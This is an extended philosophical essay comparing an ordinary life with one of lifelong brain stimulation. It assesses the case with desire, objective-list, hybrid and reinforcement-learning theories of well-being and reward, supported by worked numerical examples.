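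Heathwood extends the idea to being pleased about things in general. He holds that being pleased that something is so means wanting it to be so for its own sake while believing that it is. He tests this on Froot Loops, a cereal he had loved as a child. He wanted some, got them and hated them. But by the time he was tasting them, he no longer wanted to taste them, so he never had the desire and the belief at the same time. The reverse happened with an unexpected shoulder massage, which he had no desire for beforehand but wanted as soon as it began.

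A desire theorist who accepts this can count a desire as satisfied when the person believes she is getting what she wants. The woman with the implant wants to be feeling what she feels, and she knows she is feeling it. The hedonist rated her pleasure at 7, which comes to 420 over sixty years. On Heathwood's account, that 7 is the strength of her desire to be having the experience, so the desire theorist must also put her total at 420.

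The timing of the desire matters. Brandt suggested that a pleasant experience is one that makes a person want it to continue. If an electrode made the woman press a button over and over, the experience would seem to pass that test. Heathwood's test is whether she wants the experience while she is having it. If wanting can occur without liking, the experience could fail this test at every moment, because she could desperately want each burst of stimulation but stop wanting it when it arrived.

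On a theory that counts only people's preferences about their own experiences, a painful experience can still be better for someone than a blissful one. Parfit mentions that Sigmund Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On such a theory, thinking in torment was better for him. A woman with Freud's priorities would be badly off in the stimulated life, however pleasant it felt, if she kept those priorities after the operation.

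Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, argues against the reduction of pleasure to desire and belief with the example of Barbara, who is watching a sport she once loved. She wants to go on watching and knows that she is watching, but depression has left her too numb to feel any pleasure. Heathwood might reply that she doesn't want to watch the game for its own sake, but only in the hope of enjoying it later. Smithies does say that she hopes to begin enjoying it, which leaves room for this reply. But it seems possible for a depressed person to want something for its own sake and feel nothing on getting it, and one real case would refute the reduction.

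Smithies instead explains desire in terms of pleasure, proposing that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it or displeasure when imagining its absence. On this view, a woman who kept pressing the button but felt neither pleasure nor displeasure when she imagined having or losing the current wouldn't want it.

### Desire as a state of the reward system

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder set out a reward theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) formulates it, to desire something is to use representations of it "to drive reward-based learning". Desires usually lead to action and pleasure too, but on this theory those are effects of desire, not what desire is.

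*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains the theory with Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. When he sees the smile, his brain releases a positive learning signal, which makes him more likely to repeat the step. Juan wants the smile, or the approval it expresses, because his brain is organised so that representing it contributes to such a signal. He still wants approval when he is asleep and no signal is occurring. The desire is therefore the lasting connection between representing approval and the signal, rather than the signal itself. Pober compares seeing the smile to pressing a switch, and the learning signal to a light bulb turning on.

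Suppose a woman wants her partner to smile. An electrode can produce the reward signal that would normally follow the smile, even though her partner hasn't smiled and her brain hasn't represented a smile. So on the reward theory of desire, stimulation can produce many reward signals without satisfying any desire. The stimulated life might therefore contain very little of what a desire theorist values.

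Schroeder thinks pleasure represents an increase in how well a person's desires are satisfied, relative to what she expected. If he is right and the brain stimulation feels good, her pleasure is a kind of illusion, since it represents her as getting what she wants when she isn't. The review *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds little reason to accept this account, partly because it doesn't fit well with pleasures that were fully expected or with being in a relaxed mood.

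The woman could still acquire a real desire for the current. The reward theory implies only that the signal isn't enough to give her one. She knows when the implant is on, and if the thought "it's on" came to drive learning in its own right, she would want it to be on. She would have one satisfied desire in place of the many she has lost, and the earlier questions about counting and changed desires would apply again.

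The theory has some strange consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way. According to the Notre Dame review, Schroeder also has to treat a hungry child's desire for a bread roll as only a means to satisfying unconscious desires, such as one for a certain blood sugar level. The nurses would then satisfy many of the stimulated woman's deepest desires by feeding her properly, but most people don't mean this when they say a life is good because the person gets what she wants.

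Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects to an argument Schroeder uses to connect reward with desire. In ordinary speech, a reward is something given for effort or merit, and people usually want it. Learning theory uses the word more narrowly, so discovering how reward works in that sense needn't reveal what it is to want a reward in the ordinary sense.

Pober agrees with Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Schroeder has picked the wrong state. His example is Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child and buys one years later. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Schroeder's theory implies that Homer didn't want the Milky Way, because eating it produced no reward. Pober thinks Homer plainly did want it, and that desire therefore depends on the reward the system *predicts*. He adds that desires make people act, so they have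 to be active before people get what they want.

This revision could reverse the conclusion about the implant. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that addiction makes the brain overestimate how rewarding a drug will be, and that much of an addict's motivation therefore goes beyond what she really desires. On Pober's version, the inflated prediction is part of the addict's desire. If the current had the same effect on the woman, she would have a very strong desire for more of it, and the implant would satisfy that desire every day, even if each burst was less rewarding than her brain had predicted.

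### Urges without pleasure

A desire in Pober's sense may explain why someone keeps pressing a button, but a desire theorist of well-being also needs a reason to think that satisfying the desire is good for that person. In *Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) offers a version of Parfit's addict to show that satisfying such a desire needn't benefit the person who has it. A device on the addict's wrist releases the drug whenever he presses a button, so he is never anxious about running out. He gets no pleasure from the drug or from thinking about it. He has an urge at regular intervals, he presses the button, and the urge goes away. Pallies thinks he is no better off than someone who has neither the urges nor the drug.

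This avoids Heathwood's objection to the original case, because Pallies's addict stops wanting the drug when it enters his blood. If Pallies is right about the addict, a summative theory is wrong to award points for the strength of an urge, and the stimulated woman's 40 a day could be worth nothing.

Pallies concludes that people's attitudes make things good for them only when those attitudes involve pleasure. If you are disposed to take pleasure in having a cat, then having a cat is good for you, and so is the pleasure. This view differs from hedonism because the cat itself counts as one of the good things in your life. It also differs from most desire theories, because having an urge for something or coolly judging it worthwhile isn't enough to make it good for you.

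The philosopher David Chalmers's "Vulcans" challenge this view. They are conscious and want to advance science and help others, but they never feel pleasure or displeasure. It is natural to think that success would be good for them. Pallies replies that nobody has explained what it would be like for them to care about anything without any pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Readers who can imagine a joyless scientist whose life goes well will think this reply dismisses the challenge too quickly.

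On Pallies's view, you take pleasure *in* something only if your experience represents it. If solar flares caused you to feel pleasure, you wouldn't be taking pleasure in them, because your experience wouldn't represent them. The same may be true of an electrode. The woman might feel intense pleasure for sixty years and take pleasure in nothing beyond the feeling itself. In the ordinary life she takes pleasure in her friends, her food and her Portuguese novels, and on this view all of them are good for her in addition to the pleasure. But Pallies doesn't say how much such things count relative to pleasure, so the stimulated life could still be better if the current produced enough pleasure.

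## The view that the real goods of a life would be missing

Objective list theorists drop Pallies's condition that a thing is good for a person only if she is disposed to enjoy it. On their view, the stimulated woman may have lost a great deal even if she is delighted with the exchange.

Objective list theorists disagree about which things belong on the list. The list in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) includes moral goodness and the awareness of true beauty. It also names bad things, such as being deceived or betrayed, losing one's liberty or dignity, and enjoying cruelty. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, lists loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, includes health but leaves out pleasure, which he thinks seldom satisfies anyone for long.

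The Edinburgh philosopher Guy Fletcher gives a longer list in his 2016 survey of these theories. Butlin sorts its items into experiential goods, social goods and "perfectionist" goods, which involve developed capacities. Here is how the stimulated life does on each.

| Good | In the stimulated life | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Experiential* | | |
| Pleasure | Present, if the current feels good | Whether it does is a question about brains |
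| Happiness | Disputed | She may be contented, but happiness may also require a favourable view of her life |
| Aesthetic experience | Absent | A bare sensation isn't an experience of music or a landscape |
| *Social* | | |
| Friendship | Absent after the early years | Her friends stop coming, and to the nurses she is a patient |
| Virtue | Disputed | She has little chance to act well, but she might still care about people |
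| *Perfectionist* | | |
| Knowledge | Mostly absent | She keeps some of what she knew at twenty-five and learns little more |
| Achievement | Absent | She isn't trying to do anything, and the implant runs without her |
| Development of abilities | Absent | The abilities she had go unused |
| Rational activity | Disputed | The current may or may not leave her able, or inclined, to think |
| Excellence in play, work and agency | Absent | She hardly plays, works or acts |

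The ordinary life contains some of every good in the table. The stimulated life has at most one clear good, plus health if we use Reichlin's list. It does better on Parfit's list of bad things, since nobody has deceived or betrayed her.

A life of plain stimulation is also poorer than one in Nozick's experience machine, where a person would at least seem to have friends and a job, and might be moved by real music. The woman doesn't even seem to herself to have a friend, so she would get no value from friendship even if an imaginary friendship were worth half as much as a real one.

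Fletcher, in *Objective List Theories*, finds it easy to justify preferring a life outside the experience machine, because that life contains achievement and friendship. The same justification counts against a life of brain stimulation, but philosophers draw up their lists of goods partly by imagining lives and judging which are better. If our dislike of stimulated lives helped put friendship on the list, the list can't independently support that dislike.

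### Pleasure in something real

Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, gives a formula for Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, which discounts a pleasure when it rests on a mistake. Let I be the intensity of a pleasure, S the state of affairs the person is pleased about, and W what the pleasure adds to her well-being. Then:

W = I, if S is actual

W = n × I, if S is not actual

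Here n is a number well below 1. Berkovski's example is a convincing "cheesecake" made of chicken. Suppose the diner's pleasure has an intensity of 7 and n is 0.1. If he is pleased to be eating cheesecake, his pleasure adds only 0.7 because he is mistaken, but if he is pleased just to be having that taste, it adds the full 7 because he really is having it.

The woman with the implant resembles the diner who enjoys the taste, so her total stays at 420. But if the current felt like hearing wonderful news, the discount would apply at every moment, because there is no news, and her total would fall to 42, below the 120 of the ordinary life. If her pleasure is a kind of illusion, as Schroeder holds, the discount might apply however the current felt. A defender of truth-adjusted pleasure therefore has to know what her pleasure is about, if anything, before applying the rule.

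Berkovski denies that this rule is still a form of hedonism, since facts outside the mind now partly determine how well someone's life goes. A review of Feldman's book *Pleasure and the Good Life* makes a similar objection. The objection is probably right, but the rule could be true even if it isn't a form of hedonism.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner changes the account of happiness instead. His *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992) explains that the classical utilitarians equated well-being with happiness and happiness with pleasure. In a 1996 book, he kept the link between well-being and happiness but defined happiness as satisfaction with one's life. This satisfaction must also be authentic, meaning that the person is informed about her life and that her judgement of it is autonomous, or truly her own.

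The stimulated woman seems well enough informed, but it is harder to say whether her satisfaction is autonomous. One reason for doubt is that the current may make her satisfied by acting on her brain, without her weighing up anything about her life. But an antidepressant also acts on the brain, and few of us would discount the judgment of a patient on one who says her life is worth living again. Sumner's defender needs to explain how the two cases differ, perhaps by pointing out that the patient's satisfaction still responds to how her life is going, whereas the woman's would be the same whatever happened to her.

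Petersen (2008) doubts both of Sumner's requirements and adds that it is unclear which of a person's later, informed judgements should have authority. Suppose the surgeon switches the implant off for an hour when the woman is forty and asks her how her life has gone. She is appalled while it is off and satisfied after he switches it on again, even though she has the same facts both times.

### Pleasure in something worthwhile

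At the end of his appendix on well-being, Parfit suggests that hedonists and list theorists may each have seen half of the truth. Perhaps what is good for someone is to have knowledge, love or the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting to have it, and either the having or the wanting alone has "little or no value". Woodard's *Hybrid Theories* describes several such views. Shelly Kagan proposes that a person is well off if and only if her life contains objective goods and she enjoys having them. For Joseph Raz, well-being is success in pursuing worthwhile goals. Richard Kraut requires that we love something worth loving. His example is a man who hires a crew and trucks to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt. Kraut thinks this does the man no good, even though he gets what he wants.

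The woman is in much the same position as the icicle man. She may be thoroughly absorbed in the stimulation, but if a bare sensation isn't an objective good, a theorist who requires both absorption and an objective good has to say that sixty years of it add nothing to her well-being.

That is hard to believe, and the philosopher Brad Hooker gives an example against it. Ajay, who has had some success in pursuing worthwhile goals, is introduced to a drink he can savour before bed, or starts having very pleasant dreams. Surely this makes him a little better off, which is all Hooker claims. But if a nightly drink adds a little, it isn't obvious why an intense pleasure lasting for decades shouldn't add a lot.

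Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, thinks Parfit's talk of two halves is misleading. Someone who enjoys a massage while reading poetry he doesn't enjoy has both a pleasure and an objective good, but hybrid theorists want him to take pleasure *in* the poetry. Hurka therefore doesn't count the pleasure of a massage or of chocolate as half of the valuable combination. If such pleasures make a life better, which he finds plausible, then pleasure is a separate good on the list.

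If the current ran while somebody read Jane Austen, she would have both the novel and the pleasure, but a hybrid theorist would say the two merely coincided unless she was enjoying the novel itself. Kagan also wants the good thing to cause the enjoyment, and here the electrode causes it. So giving the stimulated woman her books and friends back wouldn't satisfy him if the current still supplied all the pleasure.

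### What hedonists say against the list

A hedonist can ask what friendship, knowledge and achievement have in common that makes them all good. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, answers by distinguishing a list of what is good from an explanation of why it is good. Similarly, the Ten Commandments list wrong actions, whereas the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them explains what makes them wrong. On Fletcher's account, hedonism is also a list, with one item, and hedonists have no informative answer to why pleasure is good, since all explanation stops somewhere. This seems fair, although the hedonist leaves fewer items unexplained and never has to weigh friendship against knowledge.

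Reichlin tries to give the explanation. He argues that the items on the list are all desirable, and he gives five marks of desirability:

- most people want the thing most of the time
- most people who get it welcome it, even if they hadn't wanted it
- the satisfaction it gives lasts
- people who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it
- people miss it badly when they lose it

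Friendship meets Reichlin's five marks, but brain stimulation might nearly meet them too. In the imagined case the effect never wears off, and the woman may well welcome it and might miss it terribly if it stopped. Stimulation fails mainly because most people don't want an implant. If implants became popular, Reichlin would have to add stimulation to his list or find another reason to exclude it. He has one, since he treats people's desires only as evidence and grounds desirability in features of human nature, such as our being social animals. But then human nature explains what is desirable, so the five marks add rather little.

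Another objection is that a list theorist may call something good for a person who feels nothing for it. The philosopher Peter Railton thought it would be "intolerably alienated" to suppose that someone's good might fail to engage her in any way. Fletcher replies that every good on his own list (achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue) already involves some favourable attitude. Friendship requires affection, for example, so a woman who feels nothing for her visitors isn't friends with them. On this view, the nurses couldn't restore what she has lost just by bringing her old friends in, because she would also have to care about them again.

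Woodard notes that the reply doesn't cover knowledge, which a person can have without caring about it, and that someone could be happy without valuing happiness. Hedonists face a similar problem. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. Hedonists must say that any pleasure he feels is good for him, whatever he thinks of it.

The most serious objection is that we may value the items on the list only because they usually bring pleasure. Reichlin thinks friendship makes life better even when it means sharing someone's grief. A hedonist will answer that such friendships bring more pleasure than pain over the years. Fletcher's method for testing a list gives a cleaner comparison. We start with two people who have exactly the same goods, add one thing to one of their lives, and ask whether they are still equally well off. Suppose two women with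 identical implants are both held at 7 for sixty years, but one also has a friend who visits every Thursday, and the two friends love each other. If she is better off than the other woman, it can't be because she has more pleasure.

Many people will say she is better off. A hedonist can deny this. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* argues that nothing can benefit or harm someone unless it affects her experience, which might seem to help the hedonist. Berkovski's example of Silvio makes this principle attractive. Silvio has a cancer that never causes a symptom, and he dies in a car accident without ever learning he had it. The tumours do seem to have made his life no worse for him, which seems to count against Reichlin's claim that health is good in itself.

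But Bramble's principle that only what affects experience matters helps the hedonist less here than against the experience machine. A conversation with a friend feels different from an afternoon alone with brain stimulation, even if the two are equally pleasant. Somebody could therefore accept the principle and still count friendship as a good, and Fletcher observes that some list theories satisfy it. The hedonist needs the stronger claim that experiences differ in value only through their pleasantness, which is the point in dispute.

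### How much worse?

If pleasure is one good among several, the stimulated life could still be better. It scores 420 for pleasure and the ordinary life scores 120, so if we simply add the goods together, the ordinary life is better only if the friends, the patients, the Portuguese and its other goods are worth more than 300 in total. Nobody knows how to check whether they are. Fletcher leaves the weights open, and Hurka admits that on a simple adding view enough mindless pleasure could make up for the lack of every other good.

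Hurka suggests that a good might matter more to someone the less she has of it relative to her other goods. A simple way to model this is to take the square root of each score before adding them. Suppose the other goods in the ordinary life come to 100.

| | Pleasure | Other goods | Simple sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulated life | 420 | 0 | 420 | 20.5 |
| Ordinary life | 120 | 100 | 220 | 21.0 |

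The ordinary life is now slightly ahead. If the implant held the woman at 10, her total would be 600, the square root of which is 24.5, and the ordinary life would fall behind again. Hurka concedes that a balancing view can't rule out such a result when the pleasure is great enough.

A list theorist could instead hold that a life can't be good without certain goods, however much it has of the others, a possibility Fletcher mentions. If friendship or achievement were necessary, no setting of the implant would give the woman a good life, though her life could still be worth living. Similarly, according to *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002), the philosopher David Velleman thinks being well off at particular moments is separate from having a good life, because events contribute to a life through their place in its story. On this view, the woman could be very well off every afternoon of her sixty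 years without having a good life, because her story would hardly change.

Only the hybrid theorists who require both halves must say that the stimulation does her no good at all, and they must also deny that Ajay gains anything from his drink. It is easier to believe that her pleasure, if she has it, is a real good, and that she gave up most of the other real goods to get it.

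## Whether a stimulated life is a life of high reward

By stipulation, the current keeps the woman's reward signals high. It is less clear that this gives her a life of high reward, because researchers use "reward" in different ways. Some mean the signal itself, while others mean the food, warmth or company that normally triggers it. On a newer proposal, the signal is only evidence of some further quantity, and a life of high reward would contain a lot of that quantity.

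Suppose the reward signal has the same averages over the sixty years as those invented earlier for pleasure, 2 in the ordinary life and 7 in the stimulated life. Suppose also that the nurses' care accounts for 0.5 of the 7 and the current for the other 6.5.

### Reward as the signal

Barto redraws the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which reward reaches the agent from outside, as when an experimenter gives food to a rat in a box. He places the learning component inside the animal, so that its environment includes both the outside world and the rest of the animal, including the machinery that produces reward signals. A pat on the head can set off a signal, as can water when the animal is thirsty, or a thought or memory when nothing is happening outside. Singh and colleagues conclude that all rewards are internal.

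On Barto's picture, an implant is one more object in the internal environment. The learning component receives a number, and the theory applies regardless of where that number came from. Barto treats this as an advantage because it lets the theory cover the effects of electrical brain stimulation and addictive drugs on behaviour. The stimulated life therefore scores 420 and the ordinary life 120, though Butlin, rather than Barto, draws this conclusion.

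Barto keeps the source of reward outside the agent so that the agent can't have complete control over it. An agent that could give itself any reward it liked would have no need to learn anything. A surgeon who stimulates the brain directly bypasses this safeguard from outside the agent.

But Butlin describes Barto's agents as homunculi, little agents inside our minds. The reward of 420 belongs to one of these agents, not to the woman whose well-being is in question. A sales team can beat its targets every month because somebody has tampered with the figures, even while the company is going bankrupt. To conclude from the agent's high reward that the person has a good life, we need a further premise about how the two are connected, and learning theory doesn't supply one.

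The signal that the electrode drives also matters. The dopamine cells in the monkey experiments mostly carried the prediction error, so a current that made such cells fire would seem to produce errors, not rewards. Sometimes this makes no difference, because adding 7 to the error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), has the same effect on learning as adding 7 to r. If the woman stays in one state and γ is 0.9, her estimate of its value settles at 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70. She then has nothing more to learn, although the stimulation still adds 7 at each step.

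Suppose instead that the current holds the error at 1 whatever she expects. With a learning rate of 0.5, her estimate rises by 0.5 at every step. If r is 0 throughout, she expects more and more reward but receives none. It would be odd to call that a life of high reward, though someone watching her press a button might be unable to tell the two cases apart.

### Reward as what sets the signal off

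Barto's distinction between rewards and reward signals allows a different answer. He quotes the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's definition: "Rewards are objects or events that make us come back for more." If rewards are things like soup, the stimulated woman has a great many reward signals but very few rewards. Only the nurses' care then counts, so her score drops to 0.5 × 60 = 30, while the score for the ordinary life stays at 120.

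Schultz's definition does not exclude the implant, because rats come back for more current, which makes the current a reward by its test. Butlin's account of the reward function gives a better basis for excluding the implant, because the account concerns how we are disposed to treat *stimuli*. The current arrives after the step at which a brain works out what a stimulus is worth. The woman's brain receives the result that valuing the current at 6.5 would have produced, without ever valuing it.

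It is still hard to say where the stimulus stops and the reward signal begins. Sugar touches the tongue, nerves carry a message to the brain, the animal tastes something sweet, and a reward signal follows. Juechems and Summerfield mention that hungry animals will drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value. If the reward is sugar, these animals get the signal without the reward, much as the woman does. If the reward is the sweet taste, they get the reward itself, but so would a woman whose electrode was placed one step earlier in the chain, where it produced that taste.

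The same question arises about friends, and the answer matters more there. A reward function might cover company itself, or it might cover the sights, sounds and touches by which we recognise company. Butlin's hopeful sketch of a high-reward life assumes that plenty of social reward requires real friendships. This may be true of people as they now live, but it would stop being true if someone could supply convincing enough sights, sounds and touches.

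On the stimulus reading, we get the answer most of us want about the bare electrode, but partly because of where the surgeon happened to put it.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx thinks the trouble, which he calls the puzzle of reward, comes from giving reward two roles. Reward is supposed to be what an agent learns from, so it has to be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce. It is also supposed to be the agent's ultimate goal.

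Innate signals are useful for learning but make a poor goal. If they were the goal, science and love would be worth pursuing only as means of setting them off, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button. De Font-Reaulx argues that we don't regard button-pressing that way. We treat compulsive scrolling through bad news on a phone as a kind of malfunction, and on reflection we can resist it.

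His solution, evidentialism, separates the two jobs. Reward signals teach the mind, but its goal is "basic value", a hidden quantity that it tries to estimate and maximise. (This is separate from value in the technical sense.) The comparison is with sight. Light from a tree produces a signal at the retina, which the brain uses to judge how far away the tree is. Because the judgement is about the tree, nobody would try to get closer to it by tampering with their retina.

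In a standard reinforcement learning problem, the number r both updates the agent's estimates and is the thing it maximises. De Font-Reaulx replaces the second role with a hidden parameter, θ, that fixes the basic value u of each step:

u_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is what it did, and s′ is the state it ended up in. The agent never observes θ. It receives an observation, o, whose probability depends on θ, and uses everything observed so far to form a belief about which θ is true. It then chooses an action by averaging over the possible values of θ.

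An example shows what this does to the implant. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that a new experience has high or low basic value. Her reward signal is strong nine times in ten if the value is high and one time in ten if it is low. She tries it and the signal is strong. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the value is high becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose she knows that an electrode was running and would have made the signal strong whether or not the experience was worth having. The calculation becomes (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5, the same probability she started with, so she has learned nothing from the signal. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured signal to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source.

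Lorell, writing online about a similar idea, gives the example of someone who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae, and is disgusted. If she then realises that she has a built-in aversion to ants in her mouth, her disgust becomes weaker evidence that she doesn't value the dish, just as a wet pavement becomes weaker evidence of rain once we learn that the sprinklers were on.

Most learning in brains probably doesn't involve Bayes's rule, so de Font-Reaulx also asks when the simple learning rule would find the right values if it used the signal in place of r. One sufficient condition is that the signal is correct on average for each step:

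E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

Noise in the signal is then harmless. If an apple has a basic value of 1 and the signal is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, a learner that makes smaller and smaller corrections will end up with an estimate of 1. (The proof assumes that the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state, which is unrealistic for a brain.) Bias, however, causes a lasting error. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a creature whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal follows sugar. If cake is worth 0.2 and the signal for cake averages 0.9, the estimate goes to 0.9, and eating more cake will never correct it.

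The implant is an extreme case of the same failure. If a typical moment of the stimulated life has a basic value of 0.5 and the signal is 7, the simple learner's estimate settles at 7, and another sixty years of experience wouldn't change it.

This makes the comparison with an optical illusion less reassuring. Two lines can still look unequal after we have measured them and found them the same. The woman knows about her implant and can discount the signal when she thinks about it, but the simpler learning system in her head has no access to that knowledge. De Font-Reaulx claims that a *rational* agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because it would be deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own goal. But plenty of people can't stop scrolling even though they understand exactly why.

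Our reluctance to press the button doesn't show that evidentialism is true either. *Reward Function Design* explains a similar reluctance without a hidden quantity. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would favour the drug, but they plan ahead using their learned values, which are against it. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, which in effect changes their reward function to match those values. The same explanation would apply to a woman who turned down the implant at twenty-five, because she would have learned to value her friends but not yet the current.

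### What the signal would be evidence of

Under evidentialism, we can't score the stimulated life without an account of basic value. Suppose the signals in the ordinary life are right on average, so its score is still 120, and the nurses' care is again worth 30. If x is the average basic value of being stimulated, the stimulated life scores 30 + 60x, which is more than 120 if x is above 1.5. The size of the signal doesn't help us find x, because the current would produce the same signal whatever x was.

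| What "reward" refers to | Stimulated life | Ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | 420 | 120 |
| The stimuli that normally set it off | 30 | 120 |
| Basic value, if stimulation has none | 30 | 120 |
| Basic value, if it is pleasure and the current is as pleasant as the signal is strong | 420 | 120 |

A hedonist can therefore accept everything de Font-Reaulx says about evidence and still approve of the implant. The hedonist would say that the signal is misleading about soup and friends but happens to come with plenty of what it normally indicates.

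De Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by what it does in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who maximises holiness. Kurt's estimates of how holy things are can explain everything he does, even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes such estimates accurate as a further question.

That seems right as psychology, but it weakens the case against the implant. If nothing is holy, a vision caused by a migraine is no more misleading about holiness than one that comes during prayer. We can call the woman's signals misleading only if there is a fact for them to misrepresent. Finding such a fact wouldn't be enough. If Kurt's estimates tracked the number of hours he spends kneeling on stone, he could score very highly and have a wretched life. Lorell also asks what the "real values" behind the signals are, but defers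 the question.

De Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, argues that people represent value as independent of themselves, so a rational agent doesn't decide what an option is worth, just as they don't decide what it weighs. It also suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned us to read the signals in a way that steers us towards what is good for us. If so, basic value and well-being would roughly coincide, and the stimulated life would be cut off from both.

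Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, is more definite about what such states represent. He argues that valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling, represents adaptive value, meaning what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The brain appraises things by detecting what natural selection has made important, such as food when we are hungry or signs that other people dislike us, and whatever we have learned to associate with these. The resulting pleasure or displeasure guides decisions and learning. It can do so successfully only because it carries information about adaptive value, and on the leading theories of mental representation, that is enough for it to represent adaptive value.

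Carruthers, then, takes the pleasure itself to be the representation. *The Pursuit of Value* denies that pleasant experience is the reward signal, so someone who follows de Font-Reaulx can't assume that a false signal would feel good. Both would count the implant's effects as errors, though perhaps errors about different things.

Errors of this sort are common in ordinary lives. Carruthers describes someone who wakes up vomiting after eating a chicken salad and can't bear the thought of chicken for weeks, whether or not the chicken caused the illness. Expecting a wine to taste good makes it taste better. Experience can correct these errors, as when the person eats chicken again without harm or tries the wine without seeing the label, but it can't correct the woman's error, because nothing that happens to her affects the current.

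It is much less clear that an error about adaptive value is bad for the person who makes it. On this account, sex is pleasant because it helped our ancestors have children. A couple who use contraception get the pleasure without the adaptive benefit, and few of us would think that this is bad for them. If the woman's pleasure is worth less than theirs, it must be for another reason, perhaps because of what the couple share with each other.

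The simulations by Singh and colleagues also make it doubtful that evolution would give us accurate signals, even about fitness. In the grid with food and water, the best reward function gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, although fitness didn't rise in either state.

In a second experiment, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and could find food in two boxes, but only in the second half of their lives. The best reward function made opening a box relatively rewarding from the start. The agents therefore learned to open boxes during the first 10,000 steps, when doing so did nothing for their fitness, and could get the food once it appeared. So a signal can be useful *because* it doesn't match the fitness gained at each step. De Font-Reaulx could reply that the signal was accurate about something else, such as competence. But then we would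 have to identify what the signal tracked before trusting it, and still ask whether what it tracked was good for the agent.

On a rival view, the woman's pleasure isn't an error. Barlassina (2021), in *Valence*, summarises a theory developed with Max Khan Hayward, on which a pleasant experience is the command "More of me!" and an unpleasant one is the command "Less of me!" Commands can't be true or false, so if pleasure is a command, the pleasure produced by the current isn't a false report. A life of unbroken stimulation would satisfy the command fully, but satisfying it doesn't obviously benefit anyone, any more than getting rid of a joyless urge does.

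Carruthers has two arguments against this view, one from neuroscience and one from psychology. The first is that commands to act should show up in or near the regions that plan movement, but researchers find valence mainly in other networks, including the orbitofrontal cortex behind the eyes. The second is that people stare at gruesome accidents. If their horror were a command to have less of that experience, they ought to look away at once. The second argument isn't conclusive, since curiosity could be stronger than the horror, but a representation of badness explains the staring more easily. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin sets the dispute aside on the grounds that both camps can agree about the functions that make an experience feel good or bad. If that is so, we could know exactly what the electrode does to her thinking and behaviour and still not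 know whether her pleasure is a false report.

### Rewards that come from a person's own goals

The readings considered so far all start from an innate signal, whereas Juechems and Summerfield start from goals. They observe that people will work tirelessly to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain when the only apparent reward is having done it. Their model extends an older account of hunger and thirst, in which the body has a desired level of food and water, called a setpoint. Eating or drinking is rewarding because it brings the body closer to that level. They suggest that people also acquire setpoints for things like money, moral worth and professional status.

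If δ is a person's distance from her setpoints, then

reward = δ before − δ after

Suppose the woman at twenty-five is 4 units short of the career she wants and 3 short of the friendships. One way to combine these shortfalls is to treat them as the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, which puts her at a distance of √(16 + 9) = 5 from her goals. A unit of progress at work reduces the distance to √(9 + 9) = 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. A unit of progress with friends reduces it to √(16 + 4) = 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. Progress is more rewarding where she is further behind. The model therefore explains why people like a balance of things, and Juechems and Summerfield say that a balance among all their goals is roughly what people mean by well-being.

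One of their experiments gives the idea some support. Participants stocked a virtual zoo by choosing between offers of lions and elephants, and were paid according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Their choices depended on both the size of the offers and which animal they had fewer of. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. However, the experimenters set the goal by making balance profitable. The result therefore shows that brains can track distance from a goal, but it is weaker evidence about goals that people choose for themselves.

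On this model, the electrode brings the woman no nearer to being a physiotherapist, and she falls further behind as her friends stop visiting. If her distance goes from 5 to 6, her total reward over sixty years is −1, compared with 4 if the ordinary life takes her from 5 to 1.

Those totals are suspiciously small, which follows from the formula. When we add up the rewards without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. The negative reward from getting thirsty exactly offsets the positive reward from drinking. A woman who reached all her goals at forty and kept them until eighty-five would receive no net reward in those forty-five years, yet they might be the best of her life. Reward in this sense measures progress, and a life can be good without much progress if it is already where the person wants it to be.

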